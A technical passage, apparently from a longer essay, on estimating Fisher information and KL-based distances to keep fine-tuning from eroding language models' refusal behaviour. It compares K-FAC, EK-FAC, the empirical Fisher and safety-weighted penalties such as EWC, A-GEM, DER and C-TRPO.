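KL divergence also limits how much the rate of unsafe answers can change. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most √(KL/2), and no event's probability can change by more than the total variation. If the divergence between complete answers to a set of dangerous prompts is 0.01, the unsafe rate on those prompts has changed by at most 7.1 percentage points. For the lost refusals, the bound is 59 points and the actual change is 50. Latif and colleagues derive a similar bound from Euclidean distance, but it depends on a constant they did not estimate, which measures how sensitive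 the unsafe rate is to the weights. The KL bound has no unknown constant, but it weakens quickly as answers get longer, because a divergence of 0.001 per token adds up to 0.5 over 500 tokens and allows a change of 50 points.

A harmless update can have a large KL divergence. Suppose a model begins 60% of its refusals with "I can't" and 40% with "I cannot", and an update changes the split to 10% and 90%. The model refuses as often as before, but the divergence is 0.75, which is larger than for the update that halved the refusal rate.

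Measuring the KL divergence directly cannot fully replace the Fisher matrix, because it only gives the size of an update that already exists. The update formula in TRPO and the quadratic penalty in elastic weight consolidation need a matrix to choose an update. A developer can use the Fisher matrix to propose an update and the true KL divergence to check it.

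## Estimating Fisher information and what it costs

The full Fisher matrix of a large language model is too big to store. With seven billion weights, it has 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries, or about 196 exabytes at four bytes each. *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that the memory grows with the square of the number of weights and the time to invert the matrix grows with the cube. Even the matrix for a single 4096 by 4096 layer has 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, or about 1.1 petabytes. Practical methods therefore keep only a small part of the matrix or calculate with it without storing it in full.

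The memory figures below assume four-byte numbers. The times are for 1,000 answers of 500 tokens each, on hardware that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second. They use the rule of thumb that a forward pass takes two operations per weight per token and a backward pass takes four. Real runs will be slower.

### Measuring one finished update

Measuring an update that already exists requires no matrix. Let J be the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights, so that Ju is the predicted change in the logits. For a softmax policy, the squared Fisher distance uᵀFu is then the variance of these predicted changes over actions drawn from the policy, averaged over states. Forward-mode differentiation computes Ju alongside an ordinary forward pass, for about twice the cost of that pass:

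```python
from torch.func import functional_call, jvp

def fisher_per_answer(model, update, tokens, mask):
    weights = {k: w.detach() for k, w in model.named_parameters()}
    run = lambda w: functional_call(model, w, (tokens,)).logits
    logits, change = jvp(run, (weights,), (update,))
    p, change = logits.double().softmax(-1), change.double()
    mean = (p * change).sum(-1, keepdim=True)
    per_token = (p * (change - mean) ** 2).sum(-1)
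    return (per_token * mask).sum(-1)
```

Here `model` contains the reference weights, and `update` is a dictionary of weight changes with the same names. The calculation takes a little over two minutes and needs 28 GB for the update, on top of the memory for the model. It is exact for the prompts and answers supplied, so it is a good standard for judging the approximations below. The true KL divergence takes about as much computation and has no error from a quadratic approximation, so this calculation is no substitute for it.

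Choosing an update, with a penalty or a natural-gradient step, takes one of the methods below.

### The diagonal

The Fisher diagonal has one entry per weight, so storing it for the whole model takes 28 GB. Estimating it means computing the gradient of the log-probability of each answer, squaring every entry and averaging over answers. Based on the operation count, this should take about three and a half minutes.

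Like Adam's v, the diagonal Fisher ignores interactions between weights. Suppose two weights each have a diagonal entry of 1 and affect the same logit in the same way, so that the off-diagonal entries are also 1. Raising both weights by 0.1 has a true squared size of 0.04, but the diagonal gives 0.02. Raising one by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 has a true squared size of zero, but the diagonal still gives 0.02.

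With n weights, the true squared size of an update can be up to n times the diagonal estimate. It reaches that maximum when all the weight changes shift the log-probability by the same amount in the same direction. Training tends to produce changes that reinforce each other, because it moves all the weights to lower the same loss.

### Kronecker factors

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or K-FAC (2015), keeps some of the interactions within each layer. If a layer has input x, and δ is the gradient with respect to its output, then the gradient for its weight matrix is δxᵀ. The exact block contains averages of products of four numbers, two from x and two from δ. K-FAC replaces each of these averages with a product of two averages. It stores only

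A = average of xxᵀ and S = average of δδᵀ,

and the squared size of a change ΔW is the trace of SΔWAΔWᵀ. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) gives code for both factors and explains that the same structure works for the true and the empirical Fisher matrix.

For a 4096 by 4096 layer, the two factors together have 34 million entries, compared with 2.8 × 10¹⁴ in the exact block. Inverting the factors takes on the order of 10¹¹ operations, instead of 10²¹ or more for the exact block.

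Memory is a bigger problem for the whole model. A common layout with seven billion weights has 32 blocks, each with four 4096 by 4096 matrices and three that connect 4,096 dimensions to 11,008. Each factor for the 11,008-dimensional side has 121 million entries, and the factors for all these matrices take about 70 GB, two and a half times as much as the diagonal. *Compression Trinity* (2026) describes this memory use as a frequent obstacle for models with billions of parameters and stores the factors in half precision, which would reduce the 70 GB to 35 GB.

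Developers use the method on language models, often in reduced form. *Steering by Influence* computes the factors only for the up and down projections in the feed-forward layers. These projections contain about 43% of the weights in the layout above. That may be enough for choosing how to steer a model's activations, which is the paper's purpose, but a distance built the same way would not measure changes to the other 57%.

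*Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) reports that adding a K-FAC penalty to one form of fine-tuning raised memory use from 11.5 to 12.9 GB, or 12%. This percentage will not hold for a much wider model, because the K-FAC factors grow with the square of a layer's width. The method computes the factors once before training, and the penalty then needs no data. A developer could therefore enforce a distance based on confidential safety prompts without giving the prompts to whoever retrains the model.

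#### What K-FAC misses

K-FAC can greatly underestimate the importance of weights that matter only on rare prompts. For example, suppose a layer has a single weight whose input x and output gradient δ are both 1 on the 1% of prompts that are dangerous, and both 0 otherwise. The true Fisher entry is the average of x²δ², which is 0.01. K-FAC multiplies the average of x² by the average of δ² and gets 0.0001, which is 100 times too small.

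The eigenvalue-corrected version, EK-FAC (2018), fixes this. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) explains that EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors of A and S but estimates the size along each combined direction from per-example gradients. For the single weight, this gives the correct 0.01. The correction needs a second pass over the data and stores one more number per weight, which brings the total to about 96 GB. If the reference policy is fixed, a developer has to do this computation only once.

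Neither version includes interactions between different matrices. The layout above has 224 matrices. If the change to each one raises the log-probability of some answer by 0.01, the total rise is 2.24 and its square is 5.02. A method that treats the matrices separately squares each rise before adding, which gives 224 × 0.0001 = 0.0224, or 224 times less. This is the largest possible underestimate, so a developer who wants a guaranteed bound can multiply the sum of the exact block sizes by 224, but this makes the limit on updates very strict.

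K-FAC preserves more symmetries than the diagonal approximation does. Multiplying a layer's inputs by an invertible matrix M and compensating in the weights changes A to MAMᵀ and ΔW to ΔWM⁻¹, so the trace stays the same. This covers the query–key maps in attention. EK-FAC loses part of this invariance because its eigenvectors are perpendicular in only one set of coordinates. Rotating or reordering a layer's inputs doesn't change EK-FAC distances, but rescaling a single neuron can.

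### Low-rank sketches

A low-rank sketch stores r directions and counts movement in any other direction as zero distance. Memory and time grow in proportion to r times the number of weights, as in *From Gradients to Riccati Geometry* (2026). For a seven-billion-weight model, storing 100 directions takes 2.8 terabytes.

The simplest sketch saves the log-probability gradients g₁, …, g_r of r sampled answers and estimates the squared size of an update u as the average of (uᵀgᵢ)². This keeps all the Fisher metric's invariances, since each uᵀgᵢ is the first-order change in an answer's log-probability. Saving the r eigenvectors of the Fisher matrix with the largest eigenvalues gives a better approximation for the same r, but which eigenvalues are largest depends on how the weights are scaled.

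*Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) looks for the training examples that most influenced an output by projecting gradients onto a subset of the EK-FAC directions and discarding the rest. The discarded directions may matter little for ranking examples, but if a safety limit used the same projection, the policy could move along them without adding to the measured distance.

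### Conjugate gradients

Conjugate gradients find F⁻¹g using only products of F with a vector. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* describes how to compute such a product in three steps:

1. Run a linearised forward pass to get Ju.
2. Multiply the result by F_R, the small Fisher matrix of the output probabilities. For a softmax with probabilities π, this is diag(π) − ππᵀ.
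3. Run a backward pass to multiply by Jᵀ.

One product takes about as much compute as one gradient on the same data. The solver computes perhaps 20 products and stores four vectors the length of the weight vector, which take up 112 GB in total. With 1,000 answers, 20 products take about an hour and a half, and a training method that recomputes F at every step spends this time at each one. Using fewer answers saves time but leaves more directions unmeasured.

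The products keep all the interactions and invariances of F on the sampled states. Damping breaks some of the invariances. Stopping the solver early also breaks some, because its intermediate results depend on the coordinates.

*Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets* used this approach with a small transformer policy on real protein-signalling data. The accumulated training loss was 0.734, compared with 0.751 for Adam. But Adam with controls on step size and KL divergence also reached 0.734, so the compute-heavy solver added little in that comparison.

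| Method | Memory for the whole model | Time for 1,000 answers | Symmetries it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring one update | 28 GB | 2 minutes | All |
| Diagonal | 28 GB | 4 minutes | Rescaling and reordering |
| K-FAC | 70 GB | 6 minutes | Any invertible mixing of a layer's inputs or outputs |
| EK-FAC | 96 GB | 13 minutes | Rotating and reordering a layer's inputs or outputs |
| Conjugate gradients, 20 products | 112 GB | 90 minutes | All, without damping or early stopping |
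| Sketch from 100 answers | 2,800 GB | Under 1 minute for those 100 | All, if it stores raw gradients |
| Full matrix | 196 exabytes | Infeasible | All |

### Recorded actions and the empirical Fisher

All these methods need actions at which to evaluate the gradient. Many implementations use recorded actions instead of drawing them from the policy, which gives the empirical Fisher matrix. A paper's name for its estimate doesn't reliably show which matrix it computes. For example, *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) calls its estimate the diagonal Fisher, although its formula averages over recorded labels.

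Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, argued that the empirical version does not in general measure curvature. Their main example is regression with squared error. Let f(xₙ) be the prediction for example n and rₙ its error. Then

true Fisher = Σₙ ∇f(xₙ)∇f(xₙ)ᵀ, and empirical Fisher = Σₙ rₙ² ∇f(xₙ)∇f(xₙ)ᵀ.

If every error is 0.01, the empirical matrix is 10,000 times too small. If the model fits its data perfectly, the empirical matrix is zero, even though changing the weights would change the predictions. In that case, the true matrix approaches the Hessian of the loss. When the errors differ between examples, the empirical matrix also has the wrong shape, because it gives most weight to the examples the model predicts worst.

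Kunstner and colleagues argue that the common defence of the empirical Fisher matrix, that it agrees with the true Fisher near a minimum of the loss, holds only if the model can reproduce the true distribution of the data and there is enough data to find the right weights. When they fitted logistic regression to data that broke its assumptions, the empirical matrix was badly wrong even at the minimum. Low accuracy did not accompany the error. Accuracy was at least 85% in those cases, compared with 73% where the assumptions held and the two matrices agreed. Large networks usually fail the second condition, since they can fit their training data almost perfectly.

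A policy that has learned to refuse is a case of this kind. In the earlier example, with only refusals on record, the entry for a policy that refuses with probability 0.9 was nine times too small. For any refusal probability p, the true entry for the refusal logit is p(1 − p) and the empirical one is (1 − p)², so the empirical entry is too small by a factor of p/(1 − p). This factor grows with p, so the empirical distance protects refusals less as the policy refuses more reliably. At p = 0.999 the factor is 999, and a limit of 0.01 on half the squared distance lets the logit fall by 141. With the true entry, the same limit allows a fall of 4.5, which is already large.

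Sampling one answer per prompt from the policy gives an unbiased estimate of the Fisher information. It takes the same compute as using the recorded answer, apart from generating the sample. The answer must be drawn at random. Kunstner and colleagues note that some implementations use the most likely output instead, which gives a gradient of exactly zero for squared error. Generating answers at temperature zero is the same mistake.

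#### Ranking weights by importance

Li and colleagues acknowledge this criticism but note that the empirical Fisher is still popular for ranking weights by importance, partly because it takes less computation. It worked well enough in their six tests. A ranking depends only on relative values, so an error that shrinks every entry by the same factor doesn't change it.

The ranking can still go wrong when a policy is more certain about some behaviour than about the rest. Suppose one weight shifts the refusal logit of the policy above, with p = 0.999. A second weight shifts the logit for a choice between two wordings, which the policy and the records both use 60% and 40% of the time, but its effect is a hundredth as large. The true Fisher entries are 0.001 and 0.000024, so the refusal weight is about 42 times as important. The empirical entries are 0.000001 and 0.000024, which make the wording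 weight appear 24 times as important. The empirical Fisher is therefore risky for deciding which weights protect refusals, though it is reasonable for deciding which weights to prune from an image classifier.

### How many samples, and of what

van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared five ways of computing the diagonal for elastic weight consolidation. A small image classifier learned five two-class tasks from CIFAR-10 in turn, with 30 random seeds per method. The last column subtracts the training time without any penalty, 627 seconds.

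| Method | Final accuracy (± standard error) | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Every class, weighted by its probability, on all examples | 84.91 ± 0.65 | 345 s |
| The same on 500 examples | 84.57 ± 0.72 | 41 s |
| One class per example, drawn from the model | 83.77 ± 0.72 | 190 s |
| The recorded class | 83.28 ± 0.77 | 190 s |
| The recorded class, squaring the summed gradient of 128 examples | 83.38 ± 0.66 | 40 s |
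| No penalty | 69.53 ± 1.34 | none |

Van de Ven concludes that using fewer examples is better than approximating the calculation on each one. The accuracy figures are weak evidence for this, since the gap between the first and third methods is only about 1.2 standard errors if the runs are independent. The timings are stronger evidence, since using every class on 500 examples took about a fifth as long as using one class on all the examples.

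The argument for the same advice is stronger when the policy is confident. If the policy refuses with probability 0.999, the squared slope is 0.000001 when a sampled answer refuses and 0.998 when it complies. Although the estimate is unbiased, there is a 90% chance that none of 100 sampled answers complies, and the estimate is then about a thousand times too small. It takes roughly 100,000 answers to bring the standard error down to 10%.

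Summing over every token exactly is impractical for the diagonal, because it takes a separate backward pass for each of perhaps 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* recommends random estimators that avoid this. One of them draws a vector ξ of independent standard normal numbers, one per token, and feeds

√π ∘ ξ − π(√πᵀξ)

into the backward pass in place of the usual gradient of the logits, where ∘ multiplies entry by entry. This vector has covariance diag(π) − ππᵀ, so the squared result has the correct average. For the refusal weight, 200 draws now give a standard error of 10%. The single-update calculation at the start needs no such draws, because it includes every token exactly.

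#### Per-example gradients

Computing the diagonal of the Fisher matrix requires squaring each example's gradient before averaging, but standard software returns only the gradient summed over a batch. Storing the gradients of 64 examples separately for a seven-billion-weight model would take 1.8 terabytes. Li and colleagues report that many people instead process one example at a time, which is slow, and that a specialised library for computing per-example gradients does not support layer normalisation. Van de Ven found that two popular continual-learning libraries square the summed gradient, and that this version needs a penalty strength orders of magnitude larger than the exact version does. A numerical limit on the Fisher distance therefore applies only to matrices computed with the same code.

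Squaring a batch's summed gradient still gives an unbiased estimate when actions are drawn from the policy, or when the random vectors above are used, but the estimate is noisier than one made by squaring each sample's gradient separately. If the gradients are roughly normal, squaring 1,000 gradients separately gives a relative standard error of about 4.5%, while squaring the sums of 16 batches of about 64 gives 35%.

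When actions are recorded rather than sampled from the policy, squaring a whole batch's gradient gives a biased estimate of the empirical Fisher diagonal. *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning* (2020) corrects this by taking the gradients G and G′ of two independent batches of size b and squaring each entry of G − αG′. If (1 − α)² = (1 + α²)/b, the result is proportional, on average, to the empirical Fisher diagonal. For b = 64, α ≈ 0.837 satisfies this condition. If G and G′ are batch averages, dividing by (1 − α)² ≈ 0.027 then restores the scale. This corrects only the batching error, so the result still estimates the empirical Fisher rather than the true Fisher.

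#### Tokens or whole answers

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so one can estimate the Fisher matrix by squaring the gradient of the whole sum or by squaring each token's gradient and adding the squares. *Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets* proves that, for policies that build something step by step, both methods give the same matrix on average, provided that the policy itself generates the steps. They agree because the average gradient of the next token's log-probability, given the text so far, is zero, so the products between different tokens average to zero. The per-token estimate is usually less noisy.

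With recorded answers they do not cancel. If each of 100 tokens has a gradient of 0.1 for some weight, the token version gives 100 × 0.1² = 1, and the whole-answer version gives (100 × 0.1)² = 100.

In principle, one can reuse recorded answers by weighting each one by its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the process that generated it. This fails for long text because the per-token ratios multiply. If each of 500 tokens in an answer is 10% more likely under the policy, the answer's weight is 1.1⁵⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10²⁰, and that single answer determines the whole estimate.

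### A missed direction looks free

Estimating the Fisher matrix from a small sample of states leaves some directions with zero Fisher distance, billions of them in a large model. For a model with seven billion parameters and a vocabulary of 32,000, a sample of 1,000 answers of 100 tokens gives a matrix of rank at most 3.2 billion, so at least 3.8 billion directions have zero distance. If each token contributes only one sampled gradient, at most 100,000 directions have nonzero distance.

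If a method uses the estimated Fisher matrix to choose its update, the update will tend to lie in directions that the sampled prompts miss. Suppose two weights have independent effects and a true Fisher entry of 1 each, but the sampled prompts involve only the first. With damping of 0.01, the estimated diagonal entries are 1.01 and 0.01. Suppose also that half the squared size of an update is limited to 0.01. For an objective with gradient (1, 1), the best update within that limit, as measured by the estimate, is (0.014, 1.41), which is almost entirely in the missed direction. Half its true squared size is 0.99, or 99 times the limit.

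The estimate is less wrong for an update chosen without using it. For (0.1, 0.1), the true squared size is only about twice the estimated one, so testing the estimate on random updates would miss most of the error.

*Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets* measures the error of an approximate Fisher matrix with ρ, the largest difference between the approximate and true squared size of any update, as a fraction of the true squared size with damping included. If ρ = 0.2, an update with an estimated damped squared size of 0.01 has a true damped squared size between 0.0083 and 0.0125. In the two-weight example, ρ is 0.99, so the true value could be about 100 times the estimate. A small absolute error is not enough, because an error of 0.001 is negligible where the true entry is 1 but serious where it is 0.0001. Stronger damping lowers ρ, but only by making the distance more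 Euclidean.

Nobody can compute ρ for a large model, because it requires the true matrix. Independent batches give a practical check:

1. Divide the prompts into two sets with no overlap, including no rewordings of the same request, and sample answers separately for each.
2. Build the matrix from the first set and use it to choose an update in the normal way.
3. Measure this update's squared Fisher distance on each set with the single-update function, leaving out damping. Divide the second result by the first.
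4. Swap the sets and repeat. Also measure a few updates from real fine-tuning runs, which neither matrix helped to choose.
5. Double the number of prompts until the ratios stay close to 1, say between 0.9 and 1.1. Calculate standard errors over prompts, since tokens from one answer are not independent.

A ratio well above 1 in step 3 means that the method is choosing updates that look small only because of gaps in its own sample. In the two-weight example, a second set that involves both weights would give a ratio of about 10,000. If the chosen update passes, comparing the stored matrix's value with the exact one on the first set shows how much error comes from the diagonal or Kronecker approximation rather than from sampling.

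Two batches can give matching results because both lack the same kind of prompt. If one prompt in 10,000 is of a dangerous kind, two random sets of 1,000 will both contain none of them 82% of the time, and the check will pass. Random sampling would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of including even one. It requires fewer prompts to put each known dangerous kind into both sets deliberately and run the check on each kind separately.

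## Weighting the distance towards what must stay safe

Suppose one weight affects only whether a policy refuses dangerous requests, and another affects only how it lays out recipes. Equal changes to these weights count the same in Euclidean distance. The recipe change may even count for more in Fisher distance computed on ordinary traffic, because dangerous requests are rare. To correct this, a developer has to supply information about safety, such as examples of behaviour to keep, a limit on measured harm, or an estimate of how wrong the reward may be.

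### Fisher information from safety data

The smallest change is to keep the Fisher formula but average it over requests that the policy must refuse, which gives a matrix Fₛ. This matrix can be used in a penalty, which adds (λ/2)uᵀFₛu to the training loss, or in a projection, which removes the part of each step along the directions where Fₛ is largest. Both methods need the reference policy and a set of safety prompts, but no knowledge of the new task.

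Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, tested the diagonal form of the penalty, which is elastic weight consolidation (EWC) with safety as the old task. They trained Llama 2 7B on 10,000 safety examples, half harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that look harmful. They then fine-tuned the model with low-rank adapters on school mathematics, sentiment classification or Python code. The unsafe rates are averages over three sets of harmful requests.

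| Method | Maths: unsafe | Maths: solved | Sentiment: unsafe | Sentiment: correct | Code: unsafe | Code: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 6.2% | 95.4% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| Safety Fisher penalty (EWC) | 44.8% | 23.8% | 1.6% | 92.2% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| Gradient projection (A-GEM) | 0.9% | 22.6% | 1.6% | 95.4% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| Replay of safety outputs (DER) | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.7% | 94.4% | 0.5% | 18.9% |

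The Fisher penalty was too weak on mathematics. On code, it cut task performance by more than half and still left 8.7% of answers unsafe. Changing λ alone would not have fixed this, because a stronger penalty would have lowered the code score further and a weaker one would have left more answers unsafe. The diagonal matrix was probably restricting many weights needed for code and too few of those needed for refusals.

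The two better methods keep safety examples available during fine-tuning. A-GEM computes a new safety gradient gₛ at each step. If the task gradient g conflicts with it (gᵀgₛ < 0), A-GEM replaces g with g − (gᵀgₛ/‖gₛ‖²)gₛ. DER stores the reference policy's logits on safety prompts and penalises the squared difference from them, so it measures distance in outputs instead of weights.

Both methods have problems. When a tenth of the mathematics data was harmful, the unsafe rate rose to 16.6% with A-GEM and 2.3% with DER. In the same experiment, DER refused 14.4% of harmless prompts, compared with 1.3% for plain fine-tuning. Safety data should therefore include harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, and developers should also test the model on such requests.

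#### Which data went into the matrix?

*AlignGuard-LoRA* (Das, Borah and colleagues, 2025) combines a projection with a penalty. It splits an adapter's update into a part along the leading Fisher directions, which it penalises heavily, and a remainder, which it constrains less. The paper reports up to 50% less "alignment drift" on a Llama 3 model, judged by refusals and toxicity.

However, their formula computes the Fisher matrix from gradients of the new task's loss, so it can miss directions that affect only refusals, as Adam's v can. Das and colleagues defend this choice by showing that small movements along the matrix's leading directions reduced refusals. That supports protecting those directions, but it can't show that the matrix captures all the important ones. They acknowledge that results depend on the penalty strengths and on how many directions they protect.

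### Protected directions can move

Projection is attractive if safety depends on only a few directions, because removing them from an update leaves almost all of weight space free. Guo and colleagues measured how concentrated these directions are in Llama 3.1 8B, using 100 refusal examples and analysing one weight matrix at a time. The leading direction accounted for 49% of the sum of each matrix's 64 largest eigenvalues, compared with 27% for science questions. They estimated that 8 directions were important for safety and 11 for science. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that the main safety directions from a single example overlap with those from a full batch, with a score above 0.8. Its method removes the part of each task gradient that conflicts with safety.

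The concentration may partly reflect the data. Refusals use similar wording, so they produce similar gradients, and a matrix built from 100 gradients has rank at most 100 anyway. A few directions may describe how a model says "I'm sorry" without covering how it recognises each kind of danger.

The eigenvalues of the protected directions also change. Guo and colleagues found that safety training lowered the leading eigenvalues by roughly a factor of 100 in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then raised the leading eigenvalue 11.2-fold in one of the last layer's feed-forward matrices, while the middle layers became flatter still. Fine-tuning on science questions raised the last-layer eigenvalue only 1.2-fold. In the 11.2-fold case, a penalty frozen at the aligned model would be about 11 times too weak in that direction, and a fixed limit would allow a change 3.3 times too long.

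Some of this is an artefact of using recorded refusals. When the refusal probability rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the empirical Fisher entry for the refusal logit falls by a factor of 100, but the true Fisher entry by only a factor of nine. This cannot explain everything, because a factor common to all layers would have raised the middle layers along with the last one after fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues also provide independent evidence about the last layer. Copying its activations from the safe model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusal tokens over compliance tokens.

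#### Why a harmless first step is not enough

Springer and colleagues also derive how fast the curvature of the task loss bends training into a protected direction. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the weights after time t are approximately

θ(t) − θ₀ = −tg + (t²/2)Hg,

where g is the initial task gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the task loss. Even if g has no component in a protected direction, Hg may have one. The movement in that direction then grows with t², and the safety loss, which is quadratic in the movement, grows with t⁴.

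Suppose the task loss is −w₁ − 0.1w₁w₂, training starts from (0, 0), and only w₂ affects safety. The first step changes only w₁, but the gradient for w₂ grows with w₁, so w₂ reaches about 0.05 at t = 1 and 0.2 at t = 2. With a safety Fisher entry of 1 for w₂, half the squared distance rises from 0.00125 to 0.02, so doubling the training time multiplies it by 16.

Projecting every step would keep w₂ at zero in this example. The theorem covers training without such a projection, so it does not show that repeated projection must fail. Repeated projection fails because the protected directions can rotate. In the two-weight policy with logit w₁w₂, the sensitive direction at (1, 1) is (1, 1), and a fixed projection permits movement along (1, −1). By (1.5, 0.5), the sensitive direction has turned by 27 degrees. A step of (0.1, −0.1) from there lowers the logit by 0.11, compared with 0.01 for the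 same step from (1, 1).

The optimiser can also undo a projection. Suppose the protected direction is (1, 1) and the projected gradient is (1, −1). If Adam's √v is 1 for the first weight and 10 for the second, the step is proportional to (−1, 0.1), and 40% of its squared length lies along the protected direction. The projection therefore has to come after the optimiser's rescaling.

Guo and colleagues' experiments support the view that initial conflict is only part of the problem. They fine-tuned models on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients were least similar to a harmful gradient. The model with 256 extra safety examples then gave unsafe answers to 54.2% of harmful requests, compared with 83.0% after fine-tuning on random examples. With another selection method and a model trained on 10,000 safety examples, the low-conflict data led to more unsafe answers than random data (70.6% against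 63.4%).

Springer and colleagues also tested whether safety Fisher distance predicts damage. They built the Fisher matrix from 100 safe answers, compressed it by random projection, and measured updates from seven fine-tuning datasets on Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B. With full fine-tuning, the distance mostly separated harmful datasets, including bad medical and financial advice, from benign ones. However, a set of Alpaca examples chosen for their harmful effect did not clearly stand out. With low-rank adapters, the relationship between distance and damage was unclear. A large distance is therefore a useful warning in full fine-tuning, but a small one is weak evidence that an adapter is safe.

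Other methods use the protected directions differently. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) chooses fine-tuning data so that the predicted update stays within a Fisher budget on reference data. The budget reduced drift but also somewhat reduced task performance when the new task and the reference behaviour depended on overlapping directions, and it had no effect when the directions didn't overlap. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that constraining weights alone or activations alone is not enough. Its method, which combines a fixed safety subspace with a penalty on safety-related activations, had the lowest harmfulness scores in tests on four language models.

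Recomputing Fₛ during training would follow the rotation, but if the policy has begun to comply with dangerous requests, the answers sampled from it will also comply, and the new matrix will protect that compliance. Developers should keep the reference policy's answers or logits, as DER does, as the record of what to preserve.

#### When the safety data is incomplete

Having few examples may be less serious than missing a whole kind of request. When Alssum and colleagues reduced DER's stored examples from 250 to 50 in the mathematics experiment with harmful data, the unsafe rate rose only from 2.3% to 3.5%. But the penalty doesn't protect weights that affect only refusals in a language absent from the safety prompts. Adding a multiple of the ordinary Fisher matrix or the identity penalises changes to these weights too, although we can't tell from the data how large that penalty should be.

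### A distance that grows near a constraint

If developers can measure harm as a number, they can build its limit into the distance. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, do this for reinforcement learning problems in which each action has a cost as well as a reward. The expected discounted cost V(π) must stay below a limit b. Let x = b − V be the current policy's remaining margin and x′ the new policy's. Their method, constrained trust region policy optimisation (C-TRPO), replaces the KL divergence in TRPO with

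D(old ‖ new) = KL(old ‖ new) + β[φ(x) − φ(x′) − φ′(x′)(x − x′)],

where the KL term is an average over states, β sets the strength of the barrier, and φ is a convex function whose slope becomes infinitely steep at zero. Two choices are −ln x and x ln x.

With φ = −ln x, the bracket equals x/x′ − 1 − ln(x/x′). It is 0.31 if an update halves the margin, 6.7 if the update leaves a tenth of it, and 94 if it leaves a hundredth. The bracket grows without bound as the margin approaches zero, so no finite limit on D permits a policy that reaches the constraint. An earlier method, constrained policy optimisation (CPO, 2017), keeps the ordinary KL region and excludes the part it predicts to be unsafe, so the constraint affects an update only near the boundary. C-TRPO approaches CPO as β goes to zero.

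For small updates, the new distance has the matrix

G = F + βφ″(x)ccᵀ,

where c is the gradient of the expected cost with respect to the weights. The added term makes movement more expensive only if it changes the predicted cost, and more so as the margin shrinks.

#### What the guarantee assumes

With exact costs and exact updates, a policy that starts safe stays safe throughout training. Milosevic and colleagues also prove this for a version with infinitely small steps, which converges to the best safe policy. The proof requires a parametrisation that can represent every policy and whose Jacobian has full rank everywhere. A table with separate logits for each state satisfies this, but an ordinary neural network usually doesn't.

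The practical algorithm cannot know the new policy's cost before trying it, so it uses a first-order prediction. Its worst-case bound on the new cost is the old cost plus the predicted change plus

√(2δ′) γε / (1 − γ),

where δ′ is the part of the distance limit left after subtracting the barrier term, γ is the discount factor, and ε is the largest expected cost advantage in any state. With δ′ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this extra term is 0.14. If b is 0.10, the bound therefore permits a violation larger than the limit itself.

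The choice of φ matters here as well. With a distance limit of 0.01 and β = 1, the quadratic barrier term by itself allows these increases in predicted cost:

| Remaining margin | φ = −ln x | φ = x ln x |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.007 | 0.032 |
| 0.01 | 0.0014 | 0.014 |
| 0.001 | 0.00014 | 0.0045 |

With −ln x, a step uses at most 14% of the margin. With x ln x, which Milosevic and colleagues used because it performed better, the quadratic formula allows steps past the constraint when the margin is small. A line search shortens any step whose predicted cost exceeds the limit. But the practical formula also reverses the order of the two policies in the barrier term, so with x ln x this term approaches the current margin, rather than infinity, at the constraint. When the margin is below 0.01, the barrier no longer keeps the update away from the limit, and only the line search prevents a predicted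 violation.

The x ln x barrier also depends on units. Measuring cost in units ten times smaller multiplies the barrier's contribution to G by ten, while the contribution of the −ln x barrier stays the same. A value of β that works on one task may therefore be wrong on another.

#### Results and missing costs

Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO with nine earlier methods on eight simulated Safety Gymnasium tasks, four in navigation and four in locomotion. They ran each method with five random seeds, for ten million steps per run. C-TRPO earned rewards close to those of the leading methods. Unlike CPO, it finished within the cost limit on average. Its total violation during training was lower than that of the other high-reward methods and similar to that of PCPO, a more conservative method. P3O, which adds a penalty to the objective, had fewer violations but earned less reward.

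Only part of this improvement came from the distance. When the estimated cost exceeds the limit, C-TRPO stops maximising reward and minimises cost until it falls to 80% of the limit. In tests, removing either the barrier or this recovery rule increased violations.

A developer has to supply the cost function, the limit and a way to estimate expected cost. Noise in the estimate matters most when the expected cost is near the limit. Suppose the limit is 10% unsafe answers and the policy's true rate is 11%. About one in six samples of 1,000 independent answers will have a measured rate within the limit, and in those cases training will continue as though the policy were safe.

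If the cost function omits a hazard, c does not reflect it, so G protects against it no better than the ordinary Fisher matrix does. The limit also applies to an average, so it can miss rare, severe failures, just as a limit on average KL divergence can. Milosevic and colleagues acknowledge that their framework makes limits on individual states or episodes harder to express.

### A metric from uncertainty about the reward

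Developers often train language models with a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people prefer. Its errors can make an update look better than it is. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models the same way on the same data. On safety prompts, their scores for the preferred answer, on a scale from 1 to 20, had an average variance of 5.56, a typical spread of about 2.4 points.

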